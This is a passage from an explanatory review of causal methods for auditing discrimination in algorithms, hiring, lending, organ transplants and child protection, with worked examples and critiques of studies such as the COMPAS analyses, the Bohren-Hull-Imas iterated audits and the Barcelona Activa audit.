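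Starting the audit earlier doesn't help much. If the changed perception begins at the defendant's latest arrest, the defendant still lives in the same place and gets the same score. If it begins further back, with a landlord who turned the defendant away because of race, the defendant might have lived in the other neighbourhood and escaped the flag. But the two neighbourhoods would still have scores of 10% and 5%, so the auditor would find discrimination in housing and miss the difference in police detection that made the address matter.

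If the police had detected 37.5% of reoffending in both places, the developer would have recorded a rate of 7.5% in each. The gap between Black and white defendants would vanish, and the court would flag everyone, including the 1,000 people in the lightly policed neighbourhood who were not flagged before. If the police had detected 25% in both places, the gap would also vanish, but the court would flag no one. An auditor who makes a retraining comparison therefore has to specify the alternative data, much as an auditor of a pipeline has to choose a starting point.

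### Why an earlier start leaves the model unchanged

Let f_D(x, z) be the decision of a model trained on data D for a person with record x and perceived group z. A flip test measures

f_D(x, b) − f_D(x, w)

If the audit starts earlier, the person's record can respond to the perception as well:

f_D(X(b), b) − f_D(X(w), w)

The training data are the same on both sides of each comparison. A retraining comparison keeps the person as they are and changes the data to D′:

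f_D′(x, z) − f_D(x, z)

One person's result can depend on how a system treats others, as when a shortlist has only ten places. Statisticians call this interference. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) considers interference likely in questions of fairness. For example, an employer who hires people from one side of politics may become more likely to favour similar candidates later. Rahmattalabi and Xiang describe an employer who thinks "I can't only hire women" and favours the next man.

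Trained models create the same kind of dependence. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), which is about detecting whether a given record was in a model's training data, points out that joint training lets every data point interfere with every other. A similar problem occurs when researchers sort documents into categories derived from the whole collection. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) shows that a document's category can change when other documents change, even if its own text does not.

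None of these papers is about where a discrimination audit should start. We infer from the formulas above that starting the audit earlier on one person's path does not change the trained model.

The exception is when the audited person is also in the training data, because an earlier starting point could then change one training record. The effect is usually tiny. In the example, removing one recorded offence from the heavily policed neighbourhood lowers its score from 10% to 9.9%. Researchers can estimate such changes with influence functions, which approximate how a model's predictions would change if one training record were removed. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) uses them to find records to prune, and reports that a model trained on the remaining data can be fairer.

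*On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) comes closer to a retraining comparison. It examines how a model's unfairness would change if the training samples had come from, for example, a different demographic group, and uses the results to recommend repairs to the data. It also warns against changing one attribute of a record without adjusting the attributes that depend on it. Leavitt raised the same problem about changing a name on a résumé, but here it applies to thousands of training records at once.

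Even a perfect repair of the training data may come after the harm is done. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, argue that constraining a model is often "too little, too late", because people in disadvantaged groups have already lost opportunities by the time anyone collects the data. They instead study policies, such as how to divide a budget for teaching resources among New York City schools, and their model allows each person's outcome to depend on who else receives help.

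### When arrests stand in for offences

The model in the example has a fault called label bias. The court wants to know who will reoffend, but the developer can only train the model to predict who will be caught. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites evidence that offending and getting caught differ in practice. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people delivering drugs than for white people doing the same. Another study used mobile phone movement to measure speeding and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for actual speeding.

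Label bias can make a feature harmful even when it looks useful. Imagine that two defendants, one from each neighbourhood in the example, have two prior arrests each. Two arrests represent four offences on average where police detect half of all offences, and eight where they detect a quarter. The defendant from the lightly policed neighbourhood has therefore probably offended more often, and may be more likely to offend again. A model trained on arrests will still give the other defendant the higher score, because police are more likely to catch that person next time.

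Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule for leaving features out. Under a linearity condition, a developer should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it rises with the recorded outcome but falls with the true one, or the reverse. Dropping it improves predictions of the true outcome, though it worsens predictions of the recorded one. In their simulations, this happens with neighbourhood when it is only weakly related to offending.

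Nobody observes the true outcome, so when Zanger-Tishler and colleagues applied the idea to the county felony arrests from the charging study, they had to simulate future offending under a range of assumptions about its link with neighbourhood. Medical data are sometimes better. Health risk tools often predict spending when the aim is to find patients in need, and one dataset records both spending and need.

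In the two-neighbourhood example, dropping neighbourhood from the model would give everyone a score of 7.5%, the same score as retraining with equal detection. The developer could drop neighbourhood without knowing how much crime the police miss.

### People who never enter the data

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) shows that a model trained on records that discriminate against a group can be biased in that group's favor. In the paper's setting, an outcome is observed only if a decision-maker acts. For example, an officer has to search a driver to learn whether the driver has contraband.

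Suppose officers search white drivers only on strong suspicion but search Black drivers on strong or weak suspicion. They find contraband in 30% of strong-suspicion searches and 10% of weak-suspicion searches. If searches of Black drivers divide equally between the two kinds, the recorded success rate is 20% for Black drivers and 30% for white drivers. A model without data on the officer's level of suspicion will then recommend searching white drivers, and it will favour Black drivers more strongly the more biased the officers were.

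The reversal requires that outcomes be recorded only after a search, that officers apply a lower standard to Black drivers because of prejudice, and that the data omit the officers' suspicion. In the arrest example, an undetected offence counts as no offence, so lighter policing lowers the score, whereas here the drivers whom officers didn't search are missing from the data. An auditor who knows only that policing was discriminatory therefore can't tell in which direction it biased the model.

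A rule can also satisfy a fairness criterion on the training data but violate it in the full population because the data leave some people out. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) studies this problem. One fairness criterion requires that creditworthy people in each group have the same chance of a loan. Suppose creditworthy applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 in both groups, and past loan officers approved everyone in group w but only people scoring above 50 in group b. A lender has repayment records only for people who got loans. To approve 80% of the creditworthy people from each group in those records, it sets a cutoff of 20 for w and 60 for b. Among all applicants, that rule approves 80% of creditworthy people in w but only 40% in b.

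An applicant who scores 50 gets the loan as w but not as b, so a flip test would reveal this problem, but comparing approval rates in the lender's own records would not.

The reliability of an evaluation depends on how people were selected into the data. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider several cases. If selection depends only on a model's input features or on group, the best possible model for each group remains correct for the full population. If selection also depends on the outcome, a score may mean different things for different groups when the model is applied to the full population. The selected data alone don't reveal which case applies. *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) therefore proposes drawing the causes of missing data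 as a graph, and uses such graphs to design a fair decision rule for several stages, a method that relies on the graph being correct.

### Searching for direct causes

Auditors often don't have the model or a reliable account of what influences its output. *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination* (Maasch, Gan and colleagues, 2024) introduces LD3, a method for this situation. It searches the data for the direct causes of an outcome and then checks whether race or sex appears to be one of them.

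LD3 takes a protected trait, an outcome and a list of other variables. It discards variables unrelated to both the trait and the outcome, and variables that no longer predict the outcome once the trait is held fixed. Of the rest, it keeps each variable that still predicts the outcome when the trait and the other remaining variables are held fixed. Finally, it tests whether the trait predicts the outcome among people who are alike on the variables it kept. The number of tests grows linearly with the number of variables, so LD3 is much faster than methods that try to infer the whole causal graph.

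The variables that LD3 keeps can then serve to estimate a weighted controlled direct effect:

Σₘ {E[Y | do(x, m)] − E[Y | do(x*, m)]} × P(m)

Here x and x* are two values of the trait, m is a set of values for the direct causes that the trait may influence, and "do" means setting a variable instead of observing it. The formula weights the controlled direct effect at each m by how common m is. A result of zero doesn't rule out direct discrimination, because effects at different values of m can cancel out.

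LD3's guarantees assume that the data include every direct cause of the outcome and none of its consequences. Maasch and colleagues applied LD3 to COMPAS, a commercial recidivism score, using public data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants. They ran it with its tests set at three levels of strictness, and the ranges below cover all three.

| | Raw gap, Black minus white | Weighted direct effect | 95% confidence limits |
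|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS score (1 to 10) | 1.63 | 0.66 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| Recorded reoffending within two years | 12 points | 0.3 to 0.7 points | −2.8 to 3.7 points |

Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, but were not detectably more likely to have a recorded reoffence. If the assumptions hold, this counts against COMPAS. But the analysis included only seven other variables, and the developer says the score uses criminal history, juvenile delinquency and other factors. If some of those other factors were left out of the analysis and differ by race, the estimate of 0.7 may reflect them rather than race itself. Maasch and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The developer could give a better answer by rerunning the software.

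LD3 also can't detect the influence of other people's records. In the two-neighbourhood example, it would identify neighbourhood as the cause of the flag and, like a flip test, find no direct effect of race.

In the other application, Maasch and colleagues studied sex and liver transplants using data on adults on the American waiting list, 21,101 from 2017 to 2019 and 22,807 from 2020 to 2022. They estimated that sex had a direct effect of about 3 percentage points on the chance of receiving a liver in both periods. The unadjusted difference in the earlier period was 4.9 points. LD3 correctly identified several factors that the allocation policy uses, including age, region and the MELD score, which measures how urgently a patient needs a liver.

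It kept weight but not height, although the men were about 14 centimetres taller on average and earlier research has linked height to women's lower access to transplants. If the tests missed an effect of height, part of the 3 points could come from the difficulty of fitting a donor's liver into a smaller body.

In July 2023, after these data end, the MELD formula began to include female sex. A flip test on the new formula would show a direct effect because the formula deliberately uses sex to estimate medical urgency. So a direct effect can indicate a correction as well as discrimination.

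### Patients who leave before the listing decision

Waiting-list data leave out patients who were never listed. A patient must be referred to a transplant clinic and complete tests, imaging and interviews before a committee decides whether to list them. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (Khan, Sequeira and colleagues, 2025) studies this earlier part of the process at Johns Hopkins Hospital for patients referred in 2016 and 2017.

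The tables cover 593 referred patients, of whom 419 completed the evaluation, but the text gives 497 and 361 for the analysis. The rates below use the counts in the tables.

| | Completed, of those referred | Listed, of those who completed | Listed, of those referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 75% | 64% | 48% |
| Black | 66% | 44% | 30% |
| Hispanic or other | 60% | 55% | 33% |

Patients in the last group trail white patients by 9 points if the comparison begins with completed evaluations, and by 14 points if it begins with referrals. These are raw differences, not effects of perceived race. Patients who dropped out also tended to come from more deprived neighbourhoods.

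Khan and colleagues mainly studied how insurance affects listing. They used private insurance as a sign of higher socioeconomic position, so their study is not an audit for disparate treatment, but it has the same problem of missing patients. They divided the effect into a part that runs through the psychosocial review, in which a social worker assesses factors such as family support and housing, and a part that runs through everything else.

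To correct for dropout, they gave each remaining patient the weight

P(completed) / P(completed | age, sex, race, neighbourhood deprivation)

The method gives more weight to patients who resemble those who left. In a simulation where the true effect was known, this weighting removed a bias in the estimated direct effect that grew as selection became stronger, but it barely changed the results in the hospital data.

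| Effect of private insurance on listing (risk ratio) | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Through the psychosocial review | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| Through everything else | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Total | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The weights help explain why. If they depended on race alone, they would be about 0.95 for white patients, 1.06 for Black patients and 1.17 for patients of other races, too close to 1 to change an average much.

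The result is reassuring only if dropout depends on no characteristics beyond the four in the weights. Khan and colleagues mention financial hardship, transport and unstable housing as reasons for leaving, but the weights reflect these only through the neighbourhood. They also assume, without data to check it, that insurance doesn't affect any other factor, such as health literacy, that influences both the review and the listing decision.

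Reweighting also doesn't count leaving the process as a harm. Among patients who completed the evaluation, the committee listed 72% of those with private insurance and 50% of the others, a ratio of 1.44. If private insurance also raised the chance of completing the evaluation from 65% to 80%, the committee would have listed 58% of all referred patients with private insurance and 33% of the others, a ratio of about 1.8. This second ratio would be the relevant one for a hospital that wants to know which patients it loses during the process.

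### Mediation estimates in mortgage lending

Studies of credit also often split an effect into paths. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, analysed 89,465 mortgage applications in New York State from 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Rajamanickam estimates a total effect of 7.9 percentage points, an indirect effect of 6.1 through debt, loan size, income and credit score, and a direct effect of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.6).

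The direct effect compares denial rates under the two races while drawing everyone's finances from the distribution for white applicants with similar backgrounds. Rajamanickam presents this as valid even if unrecorded factors, such as neighbourhood disinvestment, affect both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But the proof replaces the denial rate that would result from setting someone's finances with the rate observed among people who have those finances. The two rates are equal only if no such factors remain after adjustment, which is the assumption the estimate was meant to avoid.

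The credit scores are another weakness. The public data don't include them, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for denial for rejected ones. The scores are therefore partly derived from the decision they are supposed to help cause. With an interval that almost reaches zero, the 1.9 points are weak evidence of direct discrimination, and the paper is wrong to treat them as a minimum.

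### The outcome, the score and the threshold

A lender or court usually turns a score into a yes or no by applying a threshold, and this step can enlarge a disparity. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the example of a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A model trained on those decisions gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company then hires anyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires every man and no women.

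Plecko and Bareinboim measure the contribution of the threshold with what they call the margin complement, the decision minus the score:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

The decision, 1(S ≥ t), is 1 if the score S reaches the threshold t and 0 if not. M is the decision minus the score, so the gap in decisions is the gap in scores plus the gap in M. In the hiring example, that is 2 + 98 = 100 percentage points. The paper proves that the same division works separately for the direct effect of the protected trait, for its indirect effect through other variables, and for differences due to common causes. Under the paper's causal assumptions, these three components are the same for the best possible score as for the outcome it predicts, so any further disparity comes from the threshold.

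From this they derive two versions of the business necessity defence. Under the weak version, a score may reproduce a disparity that exists in the outcome, but the threshold may not add to it. Under the strong version, the threshold may add any amount. The company in the example could defend at most 2 of its 100 points under the weak version.

Plecko and Bareinboim also examined COMPAS, imagining a court that allows indirect differences and differences due to common causes, but not direct ones. They found that race had no significant direct effect on recorded reoffending but had a significant one on the company's predictions, and that the threshold contributed to the disparity along all three paths. The first two findings match those from LD3, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both analyses use the same public data.

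In the two-neighbourhood example, the average score is 9% for Black defendants and 6% for white defendants. The 60-point gap in flag rates therefore consists of 3 points from the scores and 57 from the threshold. *Mind the Gap* would attribute the 3 points to the outcome, which here is recorded reoffending. But actual reoffending is the same in both groups, so all 3 points come from differences in police detection.

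If the developer retrained the model on data with equal detection, all 60 points of the gap would disappear, not only 3, because everyone would be on the same side of the threshold. The court could also remove the gap by keeping the model and either lowering the threshold to 4%, which would flag everyone, or raising it to 11%, which would flag no one.

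## Hiring in several rounds

A job application partly reflects other people's earlier decisions. An applicant who was turned down for a first job has no experience to list when applying for another. If race influenced who got a first job, a later employer can treat applicants with identical résumés the same and still hire fewer Black applicants.

Bohren, Hull and Imas devised experiments to measure how discrimination builds up in this way. *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), their article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, covers two of them, one on race and work experience and the other on gender and recommendation letters. The definitions and estimates below come from an October 2024 draft with the same title (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024).

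### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

Bohren and colleagues describe a system as a network of decisions about a person. They pick one decision to measure discrimination at, then choose which other decisions to include in the analysis.

Let A(g, s) be the chosen decision for a person from group g with file s. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people with the same file:

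A(w, s) − A(b, s)

Total discrimination is the gap in average outcomes between members of the two groups who had the same qualification, q, when they entered the part of the system under study. S is the file each person ends up with:

E[A(w, S) | w, q] − E[A(b, S) | b, q]

Both formulas subtract b from w, so a positive number here means that group b is worse off. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker applied one rule to everyone. With the rule for group b, it is

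E[A(b, S) | w, q] − E[A(b, S) | b, q]

The rest of the total is direct discrimination, averaged over the files of group w. The example of the filter and the model splits a total in the same way.

A hypothetical example in the draft shows how much depends on q. A nurse asks patients about their family history of cancer and records the answers. A physician reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend a screening. Three economists study whether race affects the recommendation.

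| | What the compared patients have in common | White patients' chance of a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Economist 1 | The file and the conversation with the physician | Somewhat lower |
| Economist 2 | What they tell the nurse and the physician | Slightly higher |
| Economist 3 | Whether they have cancer | Much higher |

The nurses describe white patients' histories in more serious language. The physician seems to know this and favours Black patients over white patients whose files look the same, but not by enough to offset the difference in the notes. The third economist finds an even wider gap because Black patients with cancer are less likely to know their family history, as their parents and grandparents had less contact with doctors.

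The first economist holds the file fixed and measures a controlled direct effect, while the second measures a total effect that starts with the nurse. In both studies, patients of different races follow the same script, so the comparison comes close to observing how the same person would be treated if perceived as being of different races.

The third economist measures an unwarranted disparity, a difference in treatment between groups among people with the same underlying need or risk. The result isn't an effect of perception at any stage in the clinic, because a Black patient whom the nurse and the physician mistook for white would still not know what a grandparent died of. Bohren and colleagues count this disparity as total discrimination too, and say it matches the legal idea of disparate impact.

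Total discrimination is broader than the total effect. The two match if q includes everything relevant that the first decision-maker sees and the groups don't differ in other ways that affect later decisions. If q is a constant, so that the researcher treats everyone as equally qualified at the outset, total discrimination is the raw gap between the groups. Bohren and colleagues also treat group as a fixed trait of the person, whereas with the total effect, an auditor can change what one decision-maker perceives without changing an earlier perception.

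The choice of q can also remove discrimination from the total. Suppose a first job teaches a skill, and employers deny that job to some applicants because of race. The total includes the effect of the missing skill if q is ability before the first job, but not if q is current ability, because the researcher then compares these applicants with white applicants who also lack the skill. Bohren and colleagues call such losses of ability technological systemic discrimination. They call systemic discrimination informational when equally able people end up with different records. A later employer who knows that a record is biased can partly correct for it, but this doesn't give applicants the skills they never learned.

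### How an iterated audit works

An ordinary audit with randomised names can measure direct discrimination at each stage, but adding up the results doesn't give the total discrimination across stages. If employers hire almost nobody without an internship, a small racial gap in internships can become a large gap in jobs. But if employers know that Black students have trouble getting internships and make allowances, a large gap in internships may have little effect on who gets jobs. An iterated audit therefore also measures how the result of the first decision changes the second.

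The simplest version is in an earlier draft, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022), which they revised in December 2023 and which used different experiments. They started from a 2003 audit by the sociologist Devah Pager, who had found that Black applicants for entry-level jobs got less far than equally qualified white applicants. From Pager's results they worked out how much entry-level experience each group would have gained, and wrote three sets of résumés:

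- Set A had white names and the experience that white applicants would have gained.
- Set B had Black names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C had Black names and the experience that Black applicants would have gained.

Hiring managers rated how likely they would be to hire each applicant. The difference between A and B is direct discrimination by these managers, the difference between B and C is systemic discrimination, and the difference between A and C is total discrimination. The study's registration, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (2023), lists 208 managers.

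Ratings for set C were about a fifth of a standard deviation below those for set A, and almost all of that gap was systemic. The difference between A and B was small and not statistically significant. Bohren and colleagues had told the managers about Pager's findings and explained how the gap in experience arose, but the managers still gave lower ratings to applicants with less experience.

The later experiments use two forms of the method. The recommendation letter study again compares three sets of applications. The work experience study measures each step separately and combines the measurements by calculation, so no applicant goes through both rounds.

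### Race and the first job

For the study of work experience, Bohren and colleagues applied for entry-level sales jobs at five American companies that sell cars or car parts. They chose this industry because Kline, Rose and Walters had found that it had the largest racial gap in callbacks, so the results may not be typical of other employers.

Each store received four applications within three days, from fictitious high school graduates with different résumé layouts. Two had distinctively white names and two distinctively Black names. One applicant in each pair had held a related job nearby for six months to two years. The analysis covers 1,001 applications.

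| | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callbacks without experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| Callbacks with one earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

One earlier job raised the callback rate by about 14 points for Black applicants and 5 points for white applicants. So experience helped Black applicants more, but employers were less willing to give it to them. It is less certain that experience narrows the racial gap than that the gap exists. After adjustment for city, the gap narrows by 8.3 points with a standard error of 4.4, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

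A callback is only an invitation, so Bohren and colleagues needed more data to work out who would have experience by the second round. They surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who said that 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for applicants without experience and 71% for applicants with it. They also counted entry-level openings at these companies in each city and found a median of eight.

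A rough version of the calculation needs only these figures. Suppose everyone applies for all eight openings in the first round, each opening is an independent chance, and everyone accepts the first offer. A white applicant's chance of an offer from one application is 25.6% × 55%, or 14.1%, and a Black applicant's is 7.3%. The chance of at least one offer is then

1 − (1 − 0.141)⁸ ≈ 70% for white applicants

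1 − (1 − 0.073)⁸ ≈ 45% for Black applicants

In the second round, some applicants in each group have experience and some do not.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Have experience | 70% | 45% |
| Chance of an offer with experience | 22.0% | 19.2% |
| Chance of an offer without experience | 14.1% | 7.3% |
| Average chance of an offer | 19.7% | 12.7% |

The total gap per application is 7 points. If Black applicants had as much experience as white applicants, their average chance would rise to 15.6%, which would close about 3 of the 7 points. Those 3 points are systemic discrimination, and the other 4 are direct. Bohren and colleagues report that, in a city with the median number of openings, an audit of direct discrimination alone misses nearly half of the total.

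The split depends on the order of the calculation, which they acknowledge can matter. The systemic part is 3 points when calculated from how much experience helps Black applicants. It is 2 points when calculated from how much experience helps white applicants, who gain less from it, and the direct part is then 5 points, so the total is still 7.

The gap in experience also depends on the number of openings. With one opening, the gap would be 7 points, because few people in either group would get a job. With eight openings it is 25 points, and with forty it falls to 5 because nearly everyone eventually finds a job. Bohren and colleagues conclude that measures against discrimination in first jobs would help most in cities with a moderate number of openings.

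The openings are unlikely to be independent chances. All five companies take applications through a central system, so an applicant whom one branch ignores may also do badly at others. Extra openings would then help less than the calculation implies.

The survey may also miss some discrimination. The managers gave similar conversion rates for Black and white applicants, but *Evidence from Field Experiments in Hiring Shows Substantial Additional Racial Discrimination* reviews 12 experiments that followed applicants to the job offer and finds further discrimination after the callback. If that happens in this industry, these figures understate the gap in experience.

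### Recommendation letters for women and men

The second experiment is about applications for engineering and computing jobs. Bohren and colleagues wrote two résumés, gave each to a fictitious man and a fictitious woman, and asked ChatGPT for a recommendation letter for each of the four candidates. The letters for the men were more formal and more positive, and credited them with more initiative.

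They again made three sets of applications. Set A had men's names and the letters written for men. Set B had women's names and the same letters, with the names and pronouns changed. Set C had women's names and the letters written for women. Each of the 296 hiring managers saw four candidates, rated how likely they were to recommend each one for the next stage, and estimated an hourly wage. To encourage honest answers, Bohren and colleagues used the ratings to decide which real job seekers the managers would hear about.

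The candidates in set C scored 28.6% of a standard deviation lower than those in set A on the chance of advancing, and 31.4% of a standard deviation lower on wages. The average wage was 21% higher in set A. Men and women with the same letters did about equally well, and the women's wage estimates were slightly but not significantly higher. Nearly all of the disadvantage came from the letters, so an auditor who changed only the name on a finished application would have missed it.

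Nobody knows which words made the difference. Bohren and colleagues scored each letter on how much it emphasised ability, leadership, initiative and being outstanding, but these scores explained almost none of the gap between sets A and C.

Their method of producing the letters also has a weakness. They started with one example letter per candidate, checked that the examples differed between men and women in the expected ways, and then had ChatGPT write 25 similar letters for each candidate. If one example was better for reasons unrelated to gender, the 25 letters modelled on it would be better too. Such chance differences seem likely, because when Nghiem and colleagues had models summarise the same résumé twice under the same name, the assessments sometimes changed sharply. A fourth set, with new letters for the same men, would have shown how large these differences are.

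The experiment is therefore good evidence that managers respond to differences between letters, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from gender. Human referees also write different letters for women and men. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) studied a large sample of letters for academic economists and found that women got fewer letters praising their ability and more praising their hard work.

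An earlier decision can also affect how much an employer knows about an applicant. In another experiment in the draft, 199 recruiters saw the test scores and genders of pairs of workers and chose whom to hire. They hired 64% of the men and 36% of the women, although the two groups had performed equally well. Then 501 managers each decided whether to hire one worker, but saw the worker's test score only if a recruiter had picked that worker.

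Among workers with high scores, men had a 24-point advantage with the managers. Of this, 9 points were systemic, because able women more often had no score to show. Among workers with low scores, the systemic part was −4 points, though not statistically significant. A missing score may have helped these women by hiding a poor result. An average over all women would partly cancel these two systemic effects.

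### Five years of records from Barcelona

Barcelona Activa's hiring service also works in several rounds, but with real applicants. Galdón-Clavell published an audit of it in August 2026. The audit uses about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The data for some of the seven stages are sparse or missing.

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that is not statistically significant. The shortlists show larger differences.

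| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Men's rates are higher in both working-hours rows than in any salary band, so the salary figures probably leave out many vacancies with no recorded salary.

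The gaps are sometimes much larger within individual sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6% of those shortlisted. A matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to reach the shortlist. In healthcare, women's share rose by 4.9 percentage points between the same two stages. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

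Over the five years, the gender gap in shortlisting fell from about 6.5 points to 1.3, while the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If women's shortlisting rate relative to men's had stayed the same, the lower overall rate would have halved the gap to just over 3 points. The gap fell further than that, so women's position relative to men also improved. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether analysts changed their behaviour or the candidates changed.

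Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall outcomes would find equal hiring totals and miss the disparities at earlier stages. Those disparities exist, but the totals are weak evidence that hiring was equal overall. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically collect employers' decisions after it sends them a shortlist, so the 49.8% may describe only some of the people hired.

### What the records can't show

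Galdón-Clavell doesn't present the shortlisting ratios as causal effects, and the records don't include candidates' experience or skills. The women matched to full-time jobs may have had less relevant experience than the men, or more. If they had more, the ratio of 0.758 would understate the problem. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time gap because analysts decide who is matched to which vacancy. That removes one explanation but doesn't make the matched men and women comparable.

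Gender is missing from 24% of the records. If women with strong profiles left the field blank more often than similar men, the recorded gap would be too large. The tests may also overstate significance, since one person can appear in many records and the same analyst can handle many vacancies.

A causal audit can't start at the search, because nobody records whom the platform left out. The data also don't support estimating an effect at the second stage, the analyst's choice, because subset ignorability would require a record of whatever the analyst relied on in each profile, including experience and skills.

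People aged 55 and over are a more extreme case. They make up 15.6% of the city's workforce, but none appear in the data at any stage. They may never have registered, which would be a failure to reach older workers. Analysts may have used the platform's age filter to exclude them, which could be age discrimination. Or someone may have removed them when preparing the data, in which case their absence would not be evidence about hiring. Without at least some older candidates in the data, no statistical adjustment can distinguish between these explanations.

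Galdón-Clavell belongs to Eticas, an auditing firm, and used the firm's own method. The audit was part of a research project with European Union funding. Firms like Eticas stand to benefit from the audit's recommendation to monitor hiring systems continuously, because outside evaluators could support that monitoring. The recommendation still seems reasonable, given how much the gender gap changed in five years.

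### Combining experiments with records

Bohren and colleagues used randomisation to give fictitious applicants with different names the same work history. In real records, Black applicants with experience had already got past employers who called Black beginners half as often as white ones. This creates the same selection problem as in police stop records. It can't occur with fictitious applicants because the researcher decides who has experience.

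But nobody hired the fictitious applicants, so Bohren and colleagues had to get the steps between a callback and a second application from a survey and a count of openings. Barcelona's records cover real vacancies and shortlists in 20 sectors. An auditor can use them to decide where to look, such as at full-time jobs or at the shortlists in real estate and architecture, but can't do this with an experiment at five car companies.

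The two could work together. If Barcelona Activa saved every search its analysts ran, an auditor could repeat those searches on a copy of the database with the gender field switched and see which candidates enter or drop out of the results. This would measure how recorded gender affects the search results for every registered candidate, including those the platform now leaves out. To extend the audit to the next stage, the auditor could show analysts the profiles with the gender randomly changed and ask them to draw up practice shortlists. Analysts might choose more carefully than usual if they know a shortlist is only for practice, so the auditor would have to compare their choices with real shortlists for similar vacancies.

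## Child protection and pretrial detention

In Michigan, anyone who suspects child abuse or neglect can call a state hotline. A screener talks to the caller for about 15 minutes and decides whether the case needs an investigation. If it does, an investigator visits the family and has 30 days to decide whether the child should go into foster care. Screeners and investigators don't choose their cases. The phone system sends each call to the screener who has waited longest, and local offices assign most investigations by rotation.

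In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023), Baron, Doyle and colleagues used this nearly random assignment to study racial disparities at both stages. Their data cover 206,570 calls from 2017 to 2019 and 244,576 investigations from 2008 to 2019. Screeners sent about 60% of calls to an investigator, and investigators placed 3.4% of the children they investigated in foster care. Overall, 2.6% of calls about Black children and 1.7% of calls about white children led to a placement.

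### Children at the same risk

Those raw rates don't show whether Black and white children needed protection equally often. Baron and colleagues therefore measure the unwarranted disparity between Black and white children at the same risk. The risk that matters here is maltreatment at home, because the agency's guidelines make it the main reason for removing a child. Let Y* be 1 if a child would face another investigation within six months if left at home, and 0 if not. Let D be 1 if the investigator places the child. Among at-risk children, the unwarranted disparity is

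E[D | Black, Y* = 1] − E[D | white, Y* = 1]

They calculate the same difference for children with Y* = 0, and average the two according to how common each level of risk is.

As in the cancer-screening example, unwarranted disparity differs from the effect of changing perceived race. It can include disparate treatment but doesn't isolate it. Suppose investigators remove every child who lives in temporary housing, whatever the family's race. If 6% of Black children and 4% of white children at the same risk live in such housing, the unwarranted disparity is 2 percentage points, even though changing the race an investigator perceives would not change any decision. Investigators could also be harsher on families they perceive as Black without producing an unwarranted disparity, if they are also harsher on families with some other feature that is more common among white people and the two effects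 cancel out.

An auditor could, in principle, test screeners for disparate treatment. Screeners usually see a child's race in a database rather than asking the caller. An earlier investigator entered it there, or the family reported it when applying for benefits. The auditor could hide or change that field, although a name or address might still suggest the child's race.

### How random assignment fills in the missing outcomes

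Nobody can observe how a child in foster care would have fared at home. Baron and colleagues therefore imagined a "supremely negligent" screener whose calls never lead to a placement. Because calls reach screeners at random, the Black children in that screener's calls would have the same average risk as all reported Black children. They would also all stay at home, so a researcher could see how many faced another investigation. No such screener exists, but many have placement rates near zero, so Baron and colleagues plotted screeners' re-investigation rates against their placement rates and extended the line to a placement rate of zero. They then did the same for investigators.

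They estimate that 12.9% of Black children and 14.1% of white children in all calls were at risk. Among investigated children, the figures are 15.5% and 17.5%.

Given the average risk, we can calculate the share of at-risk children whom investigators place. Of 1,000 investigated Black children, investigators place 42. Of the 958 who stay at home, 139 face another investigation within six months. If 155 of the 1,000 are at risk, the other 16 must be among the 42 placed. Investigators therefore place 16 of 155 at-risk Black children, or about 10%. The same calculation for white children gives 11 of 175, or about 6%. Baron and colleagues do this separately for each investigator, with adjustments for place and time, and get 13.4% for Black children and 7.6% for white children.

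The calculation is sensitive to small errors in the average risk. The standard error of the 15.5% is 0.3 percentage points, or 3 children in 1,000, which is large relative to the remainder of 16 used in the calculation. This helps explain why the 95% confidence interval for the 5.8-point gap runs from about 1 to 10 points.

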